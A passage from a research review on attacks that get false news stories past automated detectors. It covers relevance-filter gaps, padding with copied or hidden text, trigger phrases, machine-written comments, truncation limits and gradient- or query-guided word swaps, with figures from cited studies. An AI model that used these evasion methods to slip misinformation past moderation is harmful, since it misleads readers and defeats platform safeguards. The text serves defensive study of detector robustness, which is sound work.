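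This pattern fits the model but does not prove that true stories were drawing readers in, since the sites may differ in other ways. Stewart and colleagues also sorted stories by accuracy, not by topic. If their explanation is right, an accurate report on a school concert could lead more people to see the same site's insulin story a week later. A detector that judges one article at a time can safely skip the concert report, which deserves the label "reliable" anyway. But skipping it matters when a platform wants to judge the whole site or a campaign. In *Disambiguating Disinformation*, Erhardt and Pentland (2022) define disinformation as a set or sequence of coordinated actions intended to deceive, and argue that detecting it requires more than checking the credibility of a particular story, user or publisher.

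People can also spread an article without reading it properly. *Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024) cites research suggesting that some people skim articles because they overestimate their political knowledge, and that others share news without reading all of it because it affirms how they feel. A filter that uses the full text to determine relevance may therefore rely on passages that many sharers never read.

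None of this work measures how much an off-topic false article influences readers, but it does make the assumption that everyone ignores such articles hard to defend. A platform that relies on that assumption would need evidence about its own readers.

### The "unrelated" class in the Fake News Challenge

In the Fake News Challenge of 2017, researchers gave irrelevant articles less weight. Fifty teams built programs that compared a headline with the text of an article and decided whether the article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side, or was unrelated to it. The organisers intended this as a first step towards detecting fake news. Of the 75,385 pairs of headline and article, 72.8% were unrelated and only 2.0% disagreed (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018, *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*).

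A program earned 0.25 points for correctly deciding whether a pair was related. If the pair was related, it earned another 0.75 points for choosing the right one of the other three labels. The first decision earned less because, according to *Automatic Stance Detection Using End-to-End Memory Networks* (2018), it was expected to be much easier and was "arguably less relevant to fake news detection". The final test had 18,349 unrelated pairs and 7,064 related ones, so unrelated pairs made up 72% of the test but 39% of the available points.

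The lower weight made sense because it cut the score of a program that called every pair unrelated from 72% to 39.4%. But Hanselowski and colleagues found that the rules still rewarded the easy step too much. A program that separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, and then labelled every related article "discusses", would have scored 83.3%, more than the winning entry's 82.0%.

The unrelated pairs were easy to separate because the organisers made them by matching headlines at random with articles on other topics. In one example, a headline about Palestinians fleeing floods in Gaza came with an article about Apple. The two texts share almost no vocabulary, so counting shared words is enough, and the best programs reached an F1 score of about 0.99 on this class. An author trying to evade a filter instead starts with a relevant article and makes it look irrelevant.

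The challenge did not test this, but the programs' ordinary mistakes suggest that it could have worked. Hanselowski and colleagues found that the three leading programs often classified a related pair as unrelated if the article used synonyms for the headline's words. The third-placed program counted how often each text used common words, and measured how similar the headline's weighted counts were to the article's. If the headline mentions a "hospital" and "insulin" while the article mentions a "clinic" and "diabetes medication", that similarity drops, although the subject is the same.

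*A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (2017), which describes this program, reports that it separated related from unrelated pairs with 96.55% accuracy. The program's errors were unevenly distributed.

| Correct label | Pairs in the test | Labelled "unrelated" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1,903 | 114 | 6.0% |
| Disagrees | 697 | 116 | 16.6% |
| Discusses | 4,464 | 262 | 5.9% |

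The program rejected disagreeing articles almost three times as often as the others. A fact-checking system needs to find articles that call a headline's claim false, but missing them barely lowers the challenge's score. If the program had labelled all 697 disagreeing articles "unrelated", its score would have fallen from 81.7% to 80.2%.

These programs date from 2017, and a current language model would probably recognise that an article about diabetes medication can be related to a headline about insulin. But a program of any age can wrongly reject many related articles and still score highly on a test that gives little weight to those errors.

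### Filters that choose claims worth checking

Fact-checking systems often begin by selecting the claims worth checking, a step called check-worthiness detection. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes it as determining whether a statement "makes an assertion about the world that is checkable". *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition, that the claim could cause harm or shape public opinion if it were false. This condition relies on the assumption that irrelevant articles are ignored, since it allows a system to skip a false claim that would supposedly have little effect.

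*Leveraging Social Discourse* describes ClaimBuster, which selected claims from political debates, as the first system built for this purpose. Researchers later adapted the idea to social media, where authors are freer to word a claim so that the filter misses it. For example, "The hospital has run out of insulin" is a checkable claim. The question "How long can a hospital go without insulin before somebody admits it?" asserts nothing, strictly speaking, but many readers would take the same message from it. A filter that looks for assertions may reject the question, and a fact-checker could reasonably disagree.

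ClaimBuster's developers acknowledged this kind of risk in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020). They used adversarial training, which exposes a model to slightly altered inputs chosen to increase its errors, to make the filter more accurate, not to defend it against attackers. They warned that ClaimBuster might be exploited because the public could use it online, mentioned earlier evidence that synonyms can change a classifier's answer, and left protection to future work. With public access, an author can submit several wordings of a claim and publish one that the filter rejects.

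Tests of these filters against deliberate rewriting are hard to find. Liu and colleagues reviewed 53 attacks on automated fact-checking. They describe claim detection as the first step of the process, but they classify the attacks by only two targets, the search for evidence and the final verdict. Their survey leaves out research on fake-news detection, so it may have missed tests of a filter. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* covers check-worthiness and adversarial attacks as separate problems, and its attacks target the fact-checking model. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which six teams attacked classifiers for biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation, but not for check-worthiness.

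The closest test concerns software that matches differently worded versions of a claim, which a platform could use to recognise claims that have already been fact-checked. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) applied typos, negation, changed names, dialect and rewriting by a language model to two sets of claims, and used another language model to discard invalid edits. In the smaller set, of 202 claims, 185 of the heaviest language-model rewrites passed this check, but only 110 of the versions in which every named person, place or organisation had changed. In the larger set, of 537 claims, 371 of the heaviest rewrites passed and 164 of the versions with all names changed. If the checking model judged well, a language model can reword most claims heavily without turning them into different claims, while changing all the names often does produce a different claim. An author who wants to confuse a filter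 would therefore do better to reword the insulin story than to rename the hospital.

### Measuring the whole system

A standard test of the detector does not reveal an attack on the filter. For example, a hypothetical platform might receive 1,000 relevant false articles. Its filter passes 95% of them and its detector catches 90% of those, so the system catches 855. If the writers then reword their articles so that the filter passes only 70%, the detector still catches 90% of the articles that reach it, but the system catches only 630.

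| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant false articles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the filter | 950 | 700 |
| Caught by the detector | 855 | 630 |
| Recall on judged articles | 90% | 90% |
| End-to-end recall | 85.5% | 63% |

End-to-end recall is the share of all relevant false articles that the system catches:

end-to-end recall = share passed by the filter × share of those caught by the detector

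After rewriting, the system missed at least 225 of the 855 articles it had previously caught, a success rate of 26% for the attack, even though the detector mislabeled none of them. If researchers rewrote articles only after they had passed the filter, they would report no successes.

Recall on judged articles can rise during such an attack. Before the rewriting, the detector received 950 articles and missed 95, a recall of 90%. If the filter now rejects 250 of those articles, including 60 of the 95 that the detector missed, the detector misses only 35 of the remaining 700. Its measured recall rises to 95%, but the whole system catches 665 articles instead of 855.

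To calculate end-to-end recall, the operator has to know how many relevant false articles the filter rejected, and finding them takes a lot of reading. If the filter rejects 900,000 articles, the 300 false ones make up one in 3,000. Someone who reads 3,000 rejected articles chosen at random will find one on average, and has about a 37% chance of finding none. Rewriting articles already known to be false and running them through both the filter and the detector takes less work, but like any attack test, it gives only an upper bound on recall.

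### What happens to rejected articles

A rejected article may still affect the detector if the operator later uses it for training. An operator who needs examples of reliable news might use the many rejected articles that nobody complained about. If an attacker can get false stories about hospitals into that pool, the detector will learn to associate their vocabulary with the label "reliable". The insulin story's score could then fall without any change to its text.

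In *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*, Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) study this kind of attack on a detector that keeps learning from new material. The attacker cannot edit the target article, so they add misleading examples to the training data. In early experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, the attack's effect varied with the model's complexity and the type of attack. An attack through rejected articles may be possible, but the researchers did not study relevance filters, so their results do not show that it works.

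However, training data sometimes treat irrelevance as a sign of reliability. For the COVID-19 part of the CheckThat! competition, Przybyła and colleagues started with tweets that annotators had compared with a known false claim. To get two classes, they combined the irrelevant tweets with those that debunked the claim and labelled both as not misinformation. These labels are correct for that claim, but a tweet that is irrelevant to it may spread a different false claim, and a classifier trained on these labels would learn to label that tweet as not misinformation.

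Publishers could also lose readers if a detector wrongly flags articles it was meant to ignore. In the Fake News Challenge, the third-placed program treated 386 of the 18,349 unrelated pairs as related, or 2.1%. If a platform's filter made errors at the same rate on 100,000 accurate articles outside the detector's scope, it would send 2,100 of them to the detector. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of accurate articles would then flag 105. Researchers who leave irrelevant articles out of their test, as Conforti and colleagues did, would miss these errors.

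A filter can also harm a publisher by rejecting its accurate articles. Suppose a detector would flag 40 of a local newspaper's 1,000 articles, or 4%, and all 40 are about health or politics. If the filter passes only the newspaper's 200 articles on those subjects, the detector flags 20% of the articles it judges. Under a rule like the 5% cut-off in the 2019 study of Twitter sharing data, the newspaper would be labelled suspicious only because the filter ignored its other 800 articles.

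## What happens when readers and the detector see different text?

The relevance filter excludes some articles entirely. A similar problem arises within articles that pass, because the detector rarely receives exactly the text that people read. The two versions can differ in two ways.

The detector may receive text that readers skip or cannot see, such as paragraphs after the point where most people stop reading, comments that few people open, or text in the same colour as the page. If the insulin story's writer adds dull paragraphs about the city budget in one of these places, the detector's score may fall while readers get the same story as before.

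Readers may see passages that the detector never receives. The detector may accept only the beginning of an article, its cleaning software may delete a caption, or the words may be part of a picture. An author can then put a false claim, for example about insulin, where only people will read it, and put harmless material in the text the detector receives.

Threat models that compare two versions of a file handle hidden text poorly. BODEGA's similarity score would penalise fifteen hidden sentences as heavily as fifteen visible ones, although the hidden ones leave the story unchanged for readers. To cover these attacks, a threat model has to define admissible rewrites by what readers see.

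### Diluting a false story with true sentences

Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, tested what happens when unreliable sites copy sentences from mainstream news into their own articles. They used about 158,500 articles that 48 sources of US political news published over 40 weeks in 2018. Sixteen of the sources were mainstream, 16 unreliable and 16 heavily biased, according to ratings by NewsGuard and Open Sources. They gave each article its source's label.

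Their detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. It used 99 measurements of an article's body, 97 of its headline, and whether the source had a Wikipedia page. The measurements covered features such as quotation marks, pronouns, sentence length, emotional words, and mentions of places and dates. One version separated unreliable from mainstream articles, and another separated biased from mainstream articles.

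The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unreliable article scores higher than a randomly chosen mainstream one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Even without an attack, the news changed enough over the year to weaken the detector. When a model was trained only on the first two weeks of February, its score fell over the next 38 weeks from 0.94 to 0.87 on unreliable news and from 0.87 to 0.83 on biased news. Retraining every week raised the final scores by up to 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. A model trained on only the last eight weeks did almost as well as one trained on all the earlier weeks.

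The researchers also trained fixed models with ten sources left out and tested them on those ten. The initial AUC averaged 0.86 for unreliable news and 0.81 for biased news, but individual trials ranged from about 0.40 to 1.0, so results on a new website could be very good or worse than guessing.

In the simulated attack, which began on 1 April, some of the unreliable or biased sites added sentences from randomly chosen mainstream articles of the same week. The added text ranged from 10% to 150% of the original article's length. The fixed model got worse as more sites copied text and as they copied more of it. The performance of the model retrained weekly on the last eight weeks of news also dropped at first, but it returned to its original level within weeks, even when the sites copied a lot.

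Horne and colleagues conclude that signs of unreliable writing, such as highly emotional language, may influence the detector more than signs of mainstream writing. Copying adds mainstream features to an article but does not remove the emotional language. The attack also seems to have left the headlines unchanged, and almost half of the detector's measurements come from the headlines.

The recovery is good news for platforms, but it depended on favourable conditions. The diluted articles used for retraining had correct labels because their sites were already on a list of unreliable publishers, which would not include a new site. The attackers also used the same method for months and did not adapt it to the retraining. Even a few weeks of weaker detection is a long time in news, because most of the insulin story's readers may see it in the first few days.

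The results are also hard to compare with those of other attacks, because a fall in AUC is not an attack success rate. AUC measures how well the detector ranks articles, so a fall in it doesn't show how many articles' scores crossed a particular threshold.

### What copied text costs the attacker

If readers can see the copied sentences, the attacker loses some of their attention. Someone who came for the insulin scandal has to get through fifteen sentences about something else, and may leave before reaching the claim or fail to notice it. Horne and colleagues therefore consider visible copying of limited use. They make a similar argument about imitating mainstream style, because earlier research found that viral posts and conspiracy theories tend to use simple, negative language.

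This drawback disappears if readers cannot see the copied text. Horne and colleagues describe a site that puts real news at the bottom of a false article in a font colour that blends into the background. Software that collects the page's text would still include the hidden news. Horne and colleagues suggest that a site could automate this, and they intend their 150% setting to represent it.

They did not measure how many readers visible copying would drive away. Fewer may leave when a site copies whole articles and publishes them beside its own, as earlier researchers found Infowars doing with Associated Press reports. In the model by Stewart and colleagues, true stories draw readers back to an outlet that also publishes false ones, so copied articles could even help the attacker.

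### Averages and warning signs

How much text the attacker needs to add depends on how the detector combines evidence. Suppose a detector scores each sentence from −1 to 1, with positive scores suggesting "false", and flags the article if the average is above zero. The insulin story has ten sentences that score +0.8 each. Its author adds sentences from ordinary news that score −0.6 each.

| Sentences added | Share of original length | Average score | Label | Highest sentence score |
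|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.80 | False | +0.8 |
| 1 | 10% | +0.67 | False | +0.8 |
| 5 | 50% | +0.33 | False | +0.8 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.10 | False | +0.8 |
| 15 | 150% | −0.04 | Reliable | +0.8 |

If ten original sentences score 0.8 each and fifteen added sentences score −0.6 each, the average is (10 × 0.8 − 15 × 0.6) / 25 = −0.04. The label changes at the fourteenth added sentence, when the average first falls below zero. In general, if the original sentences score a and the added ones score −b, the label changes once there are more than a/b times as many added sentences as original ones, here 1.33 times.

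A detector that scores an article by its highest-scoring sentence would still give the story +0.8 however much text the author added. But this rule raises more false alarms. Suppose the detector flags any article with a sentence above +0.7, and each sentence in a reliable article has an independent 2% chance of scoring that high. It would then wrongly flag 18% of reliable articles with ten sentences and 40% of those with 25.

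Requiring three high-scoring sentences would reduce the second figure to about 1%, and the insulin story would still fail the test because all ten of its original sentences remain. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because high scores cluster. For example, a fact-checker's report on the insulin rumour may repeat it several times. The author could also tone down eight of the ten sentences.

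### Three words at the end of an article

Some detectors change their label after a much smaller addition. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) present a defence against attacks that add a fixed phrase to any text. As a case study, they trained a convolutional neural network, which responds to short patterns of words, on a public collection of more than 4,000 news articles. The network labelled 75% of the test articles correctly.

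They attacked it with UniTrigger, an existing program that searches for a single phrase to push many texts towards a chosen label. The program tries different words on batches of examples and keeps those that most increase the probability of that label. The attacker can then reuse the phrase on articles that weren't used in the search.

Adding a three-token phrase to the end of every article cut the detector's accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. The two figures probably come from different phrases, since each search targets one label. The detector therefore passed 84% of the fake articles, including any it would have passed without the phrase.

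The averaging detector in the invented example could not fail this way, because one extra sentence would need a score below −8 to cancel out the other ten, and the lowest possible score is −1. Convolutional networks often keep only the strongest match for each pattern, wherever it occurs, so three words can have a large effect even in a long article. Unlike the warning-sign detector, they can also give weight to strong signs that an article is reliable.

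To test whether the phrase made the article harder to read, Le and colleagues asked 78 people to read a news article for at least a minute and rate its readability from 1 to 10. They also calculated the Gunning Fog index, which estimates reading difficulty from sentence length and long words.

| Length of article | Human rating before | Human rating after | Fog index before | Fog index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
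| 50 words | 7.5 | 7.8 | 12 | 13 |
| 100 words | 8.2 | 7.5 | 16 | 17 |
| 250 words | 7.4 | 7.4 | 23 | 23 |
| 500 words | 7.4 | 7.0 | 26 | 26 |

The changes are small and do not all go in the same direction. If each person rated one article, each average comes from about ten ratings. The test also measured readability, and people can find an article easy to read while noticing three odd words at the end. They might take the words for a formatting error, or they might trust the site less.

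Unlike copying, the search needs white-box access. An attacker without it has to search on a private copy of the detector and hope the phrase also works on the original.

A check on meaning might catch some of these additions. In a separate test on film reviews, similar two-token phrases reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to nearly zero. When the researchers discarded reviews whose meaning had changed too much by an automatic measure, accuracy rose to only about 28 to 30%. The check would probably catch less in news, since three words barely change the measured meaning of a 500-word article.

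### Comments that change the label

An attacker who does not control the article can still add comments under it. Le and colleagues measured how well this attack works using MALCOM, their program for writing on-topic comments.

The researchers trained MALCOM against one detector whose internals it could use, then tried its comments on five others. One of these was dEFEND, which looks for connections between an article and its comments. After the attack, dEFEND labelled 91.2% of cases "real" on GossipCop and 76.0% on PHEME, a collection of rumours about breaking news. The baselines were already 65.2% and 54.3%, so the comments added 26 and 22 percentage points.

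One part of MALCOM kept its comments natural and close to the article's headline. Without that part, its success rate against dEFEND rose to 93.0% on GossipCop and 86.5% on PHEME. Keeping the comments natural and on topic therefore lowered the success rate by between 2 and 11 percentage points.

The researchers then added a filter that removed comments with more than one suspicious spelling or with a topic too far from the article's. Two older programs that altered words or characters in existing comments lost about two-thirds of their success, and MALCOM had the highest success rate of the methods tested. The filter's spelling check also removed about a third of the real comments in the test.

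On GossipCop, MALCOM succeeded at least 80% of the time against the detector it had trained on, adding only four comments for every ten already there. Human moderators might also miss these comments. When people judged whether a MALCOM comment was machine-written, 61% of 46 answers were right, which is not a statistically significant improvement on guessing.

More recent attacks use general-purpose language models to write the comments. Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, first identify the words that most influence a detector's decision, then have a language model write a plausible comment containing them. They tested the attack on dEFEND, RoBERTa and a convolutional network, and report higher success rates than earlier methods, including MALCOM.

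In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) used three language models to write comments that distort facts, confuse the argument or manipulate emotions. They measured the effect with macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for real and fake news. The results below are for Weibo16, a collection of Chinese social-media posts with 182 in the test set.

| Detector | F1 with original comments | F1 after the attack |
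|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 |
| L-Defense | 0.882 | 0.706 |
| ARG | 0.884 | 0.619 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.686 | 0.334 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.282 |

The last two are language models used on their own, and Qwen had the largest fall in the table. But the attack counted label changes in either direction, and the F1 score doesn't show which way the labels moved. A program that labeled every post in this test fake would score 0.278, close to Qwen's 0.282. The comments may have made Qwen label almost everything fake, which would not help the author of a false story.

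Emotional comments worked best, with an average success rate of 28%, compared with 24% for confused arguments and 21% for distorted facts. These rates probably include the detectors' ordinary mistakes, since Tong and colleagues report a rate of 14.5% with no malicious comments and 28.7% with three. Language models chosen by the researchers wrote all the comments, so real ones could be more or less effective. The paper mainly proposes training detectors on such comments.

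Comments differ from hidden text because some people read them. An emotional comment under the insulin story could both lower the detector's score and make the story more convincing.

### Pages the crawler cannot read

The second gap can arise before the detector receives an article, when a site blocks the crawler that collects training data but stays open to readers. Horne and colleagues simulated such sites and kept them in the test because users could still submit articles from them.

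The retrained model did as well as before for eight weeks, the length of its memory. Its performance then fell sharply as the last examples from the blocked sites left that memory. Blocking more sites hurt performance more, but blocking only the site that published the most still caused a large drop. The researchers suggest a longer memory, replacement sources, or a pause in retraining when too little data arrives.

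The model was more robust to a poisoning attack, in which one or five unreliable sites published only material that looked mainstream for between one and eight weeks. The attackers wanted to train the model to flag real mainstream news. Performance fell during the attack, mainly because the model labelled the imitation articles as mainstream. The model flagged few genuine mainstream articles, and its performance recovered almost as soon as the attack ended. The sites also had to stop publishing their usual stories during the attack.

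An attacker who can insert wrongly labelled examples into the training data may be able to do more. Siciliano and colleagues added copies of a target article with its label reversed, and this changed how both of the simple classifiers they tried labelled the target. However, each "article" in their experiment was a single number between 0 and 1.

### Length limits, cleaning and images

Like the models tested on misinfo-general, BERT-based detectors accept at most 512 tokens of an article and drop the rest by default, according to *Applying Automatic Text Summarization for Fake News Detection* (2022). Many news articles are longer than that, including about 75% of those in *A New Task and Dataset on Detecting Attacks on Human Rights Defenders* (2023), which extracts details of such attacks from news reports. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) tested detectors only on headlines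 and single statements, largely because full articles were too long.

There is little evidence on how the limit affects detection. In *BanglaMamba*, Siam (2026) compared Bangla news articles that fit within 512 tokens with longer ones whose endings were cut off. BanglaBERT, which was already trained on Bangla text, had an F1 score on fake news of 0.883 for short articles and 0.843 for long ones. A model of the same design trained from scratch scored 0.839 and 0.846, and one of a different design scored 0.836 and 0.835. Scores on the long articles varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so only BanglaBERT's drop might be meaningful.

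In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), shortening every article in one collection to 50 words lowered the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922.

Other studies suggest that cutting long articles makes detectors less accurate, but they did not isolate this effect. In *Taking a Stance on Fake News* (2019), RoBERTa judged whether articles supported a claim. It was right on 95.1% of examples with 385 to 512 tokens and 92.2% of longer ones, which it had to cut. It did equally badly on examples with fewer than 129 tokens, which did not need cutting, so cutting is not the only possible explanation. *FakeFlow* (2021) speculates that BERT did poorly on one collection because many of its articles were too long.

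The opening of an ordinary article is often enough to predict its label, perhaps because it reveals the publisher's style. But none of these experiments deliberately moved a false claim beyond the detector's input limit, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who knows where that limit is.

Suppose the insulin story has 900 tokens. The first 512 describe the hospital's new wing and the other 388 contain the accusation. The detector's score depends only on the first part, so the author can write anything in the second without changing the score. But people tend to stop reading early, and the author loses everyone who leaves before the accusation. Putting the accusation in the headline would reach them, but the detector usually scores the headline too. The author therefore loses fewer readers by adding reassuring text at the end than by putting the story itself there.

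A detector can avoid the cut-off by splitting a long article into pieces and judging each one, as *A New Task and Dataset on Detecting Attacks on Human Rights Defenders* does for its own task. The operator then has to choose again between averaging the results and using the strongest warning. Many current language models accept much longer texts, but researchers still use detectors with a 512-token limit, including all three of Siam's models.

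Cleaning can also remove text that people see. Before training MALCOM, Le and colleagues deleted hashtags from comments, although a hashtag can state a claim. Siam removed web addresses and excluded articles with fewer than 20 or more than 2,000 words. The length rule affected only about 0.3% of the collection, which is harmless in an experiment, but if a platform used the same rule, an author could avoid the detector by writing more than 2,000 words.

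Putting words in an image is an even simpler way to hide them from a detector that reads only text. Horne and colleagues mention this risk but do not test it. They add that an image still needs some text to draw attention to it, which the detector can analyze. But for the insulin story, that text could be as harmless as "See what a nurse photographed at the regional hospital".

### When may a detector discount a passage?

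Before discounting a passage, an operator needs evidence that readers do not read it. For invisible text, the operator can compare the page as a browser displays it with the text the crawler collected. For text that people merely tend to skip, its position on the page is not enough evidence. If 500,000 people open an article and 2% reach the last paragraph, that is still 10,000 readers.

Whether a detector should discount a notice that a story is satire depends on whether readers are likely to see it. If the notice is in tiny print at the bottom of the insulin story, most readers will believe the hospital has run out, so the detector should discount the notice. If the notice is above the headline, it changes what readers understand, so the detector should take it into account.

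The operator also needs to know how much the passage affects the label, and can test this by deleting text and running the detector again. The test has to remove whole blocks, such as everything below a certain point or all the comments, because deleting one sentence at a time can miss an attack. In the invented example with fifteen added sentences, removing one changes the average from −0.04 to −0.02, and the label is still "reliable". Removing two makes the average slightly positive and changes the label to "false". With thirty added sentences, the operator would have to remove seventeen to change the label.

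Finally, discounting a passage must not give authors a new place to hide false claims. If the detector ignores everything after the tenth paragraph, the author can put the accusation in the eleventh. One solution is to let doubtful passages raise an article's fake-news score but never lower it. Hidden news about the city budget would then no longer lower the insulin story's score, while an accusation near the end would still raise it. However, an honest article that repeats a rumour at the start and refutes it at the end would get no credit for the refutation.

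This rule is even riskier for comments, because anyone could get a true article flagged by posting suspicious ones beneath it. MALCOM can also attack this way, and it got real news labelled fake about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME against the detector it had trained on. A detector therefore has to establish who wrote a passage before counting it against an article.

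## How can a few changed words reverse a decision?

An author who can't hide extra text in an article can still edit the words readers see. Replacing or misspelling a few of them often changes a detector's label, even though the article looks almost the same. Most programs that do this treat choosing the edits as a search problem.

### How the search works

The program first estimates how much each word contributes to the score. The simplest way is to delete the word and score the article again. If the insulin story scores 0.83, and 0.76 without the word "hiding", that word's importance is 0.07. For word i in article x,

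importance(i) = s(x) − s(x without word i).

The program then gets substitutes for the most important word from a thesaurus, a list of words that occur in similar contexts, or a language model that predicts words likely to fit the sentence. A check on meaning or grammar rejects some of them. The program scores the article with each remaining substitute, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves on to the next word. It stops when the label changes or it runs out of words or queries.

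Ranking the words takes one query per word, and each replacement takes one query per substitute tried. For a 300-word story, with 20 substitutes tried for each of ten words, the total is 300 + 10 × 20 = 500 queries.

This search chooses the best single edit at each step, so it can miss two edits that only work together. Some programs avoid this by keeping many edited versions and combining the most promising ones, which usually takes more queries.

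An attacker with white-box access can skip most of the queries. A neural network represents each word w as a list of numbers, e(w). The attacker can calculate the gradient ∇s, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each of those numbers. Replacing w with w′ then changes the score by approximately

∇s · (e(w′) − e(w)).

One gradient calculation ranks every possible substitution in the article, but the ranking is a rough estimate, so the attacker still has to test the top-ranked ones.

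An attacker who sees only the detector's labels learns almost nothing from the ranking step unless the article is already close to the threshold. The attacker can instead search for word changes on a private copy of the detector, or submit whole paraphrases and hope that one passes.

### Two edits to one article

Bogaert, Carbonnelle and colleagues did part of this search by hand in *Can Fake News Detection be Accountable?*, an undated paper from UCLouvain in Belgium that cites work from 2021. They collected 3,500 articles that 207 blacklisted websites published around the 2016 US election, and 3,500 that the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* published in about the same weeks. They trained several detectors on these articles, including a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order. The logistic regression was over 90%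 accurate, and the LSTM somewhat less.

The researchers listed the words that pushed a target article towards "fake" and the words that generally pushed articles towards "reliable". A person then replaced words from the first list with words from the second wherever the meaning allowed. The researchers made the lists using gradients when they had white-box access to the detector, and by deleting words one at a time when they had only black-box access.

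In one example, a comic article of about 220 words, Hillary Clinton punches a bison and sets fire to the American flag. Deleting "bizarre" lowered the estimated probability that the article was fake by 3.5%, and deleting "described" lowered it by 2.8%. Deleting short words such as "what" and "being" had no effect, presumably because the software removes such words before scoring.

Changing "Hillary Clinton" to "Mrs Clinton" in one place and "orderly" to "neat" in another lowered the LSTM's probability that the article was fake from 65% to 45%, which changed its label from fake to real. The same edits lowered the logistic regression's probability from 90% to 55%, so it still labeled the article fake.

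The edits affected the logistic regression more than the LSTM. The logistic regression's odds in favour of "fake" fell from 9:1 to about 1.2:1, a factor of seven, while the LSTM's fell by a factor of just over two. Only the LSTM changed its label, because its odds were lower to begin with. An article needs much less editing to evade a detector that only narrowly classifies it as fake.

To get past the logistic regression, the researchers kept the change to "Mrs" but replaced "advisor" with "minister" instead of changing "orderly". A campaign advisor is not a minister, so this edit is harder to accept as a synonym than the change to "Mrs". The *New York Times* customarily used "Mrs" for Clinton, so that edit may have worked by imitating the style of a newspaper in the training data.

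Bogaert and colleagues repeated the process on five fake articles and got all of them labelled reliable by changing at most 15 words in each. They also tried a simple program that replaced words with synonyms. On 100 test articles, it succeeded 22% of the time against the LSTM and 32% against the logistic regression. Some of its edits broke the grammar, as when "Girl Guides" became "Woman guides".

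These tests are small and cover only a few weeks of news from 2016, and both detectors are types that predate BERT. The tests illustrate the method well but provide little evidence of how often it would succeed against a current detector.

### Changing words and changing letters

The edits to the Clinton article are word-level, meaning they replace whole words. A character-level attack changes letters inside a word, for example by swapping two of them or replacing one with a similar-looking symbol. People can usually still read the misspelt word, but a detector that counts words may not recognise it, and BERT splits it into fragments that it may associate with something else.

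Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, used ready-made programs to alter about 40 false statements and tested them on detectors built on RoBERTa, BERTweet (a relative of BERT trained on tweets) and Flair (which represents a word using the letters in and around it). TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, got 92.5% of the statements past RoBERTa, 85% past BERTweet and 66% past Flair. DeepWordBug, which changes letters, got 87.5%, 77.5% and 24% past them, respectively.

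Those percentages are shares of all the statements, including those the program skipped because the detector had already labelled them true. Without the skipped statements, the average success rate over nine programs and three detectors was 65%. With about 40 statements, each one accounts for about 2.5 percentage points. Flair looks the most robust, but it was also the least accurate before the attacks.

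Many edits that change a detector's label would be useless to a fake-news author. Koenders and colleagues expected people to notice many of them, such as an altered headline reporting the death of a Hollywood action star called "Christelle Chan". In a success rate based only on changed labels, this headline counts the same as one altered with a perfect synonym.

### How BODEGA scores an attack

The BODEGA benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues tries to correct for this by multiplying three numbers:

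BODEGA score = label change × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The first is 1 if the detector's label changes and 0 if it does not. The second comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. The third depends on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of letters one has to add, remove or replace to turn one text into the other:

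character similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text.

Suppose the original sentence is "The hospital is hiding a shortage of insulin". Changing "hiding" to "concealing" takes seven letter edits and makes the sentence 48 characters long, so the character similarity is 1 − 7/48 = 0.85. Changing "hiding" to "denying" reverses the accusation but takes only four edits, so the character similarity is higher, at 0.91. Only the BLEURT score can penalize the reversal. If the BLEURT score for "concealing" is 0.8, the first edit scores 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and the second scores lower only if its BLEURT score is below 0.75.

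For long texts, BODEGA measures semantic similarity by comparing the two versions sentence by sentence and averaging the results. In a 20-sentence article, reversing the meaning of one sentence can therefore lower the score by at most 0.05, even if that sentence contains the main claim.

BODEGA covers four tasks, of which only the first uses full news articles.

| Task | What counts as non-credible | Training texts | Texts attacked |
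|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | Article from a hyperpartisan website | 60,235 | 400 |
| Propaganda | Sentence that uses a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 |
| Fact-checking | Claim that the accompanying Wikipedia passages refute | 172,763 | 405 |
| Rumours | Twitter thread that begins with a rumour | 8,694 | 415 |

For each task, the researchers trained four detectors. One was a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, which they trained from scratch. The others were fine-tuned versions of BERT and of two Gemma models that Google released in 2024, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They attacked each detector with eight programs. The table gives the results for news articles, averaged over the four detectors, counting any changed label as a success.

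| Program | What it changes | Labels changed | BODEGA score | Queries per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | Words, with substitutes from BERT | 90% | 0.56 | 910 |
| Genetic | Words, combining the best versions so far | 81% | 0.38 | 1,741 |
| PWWS | Words, with synonyms from a thesaurus | 79% | 0.37 | 2,052 |
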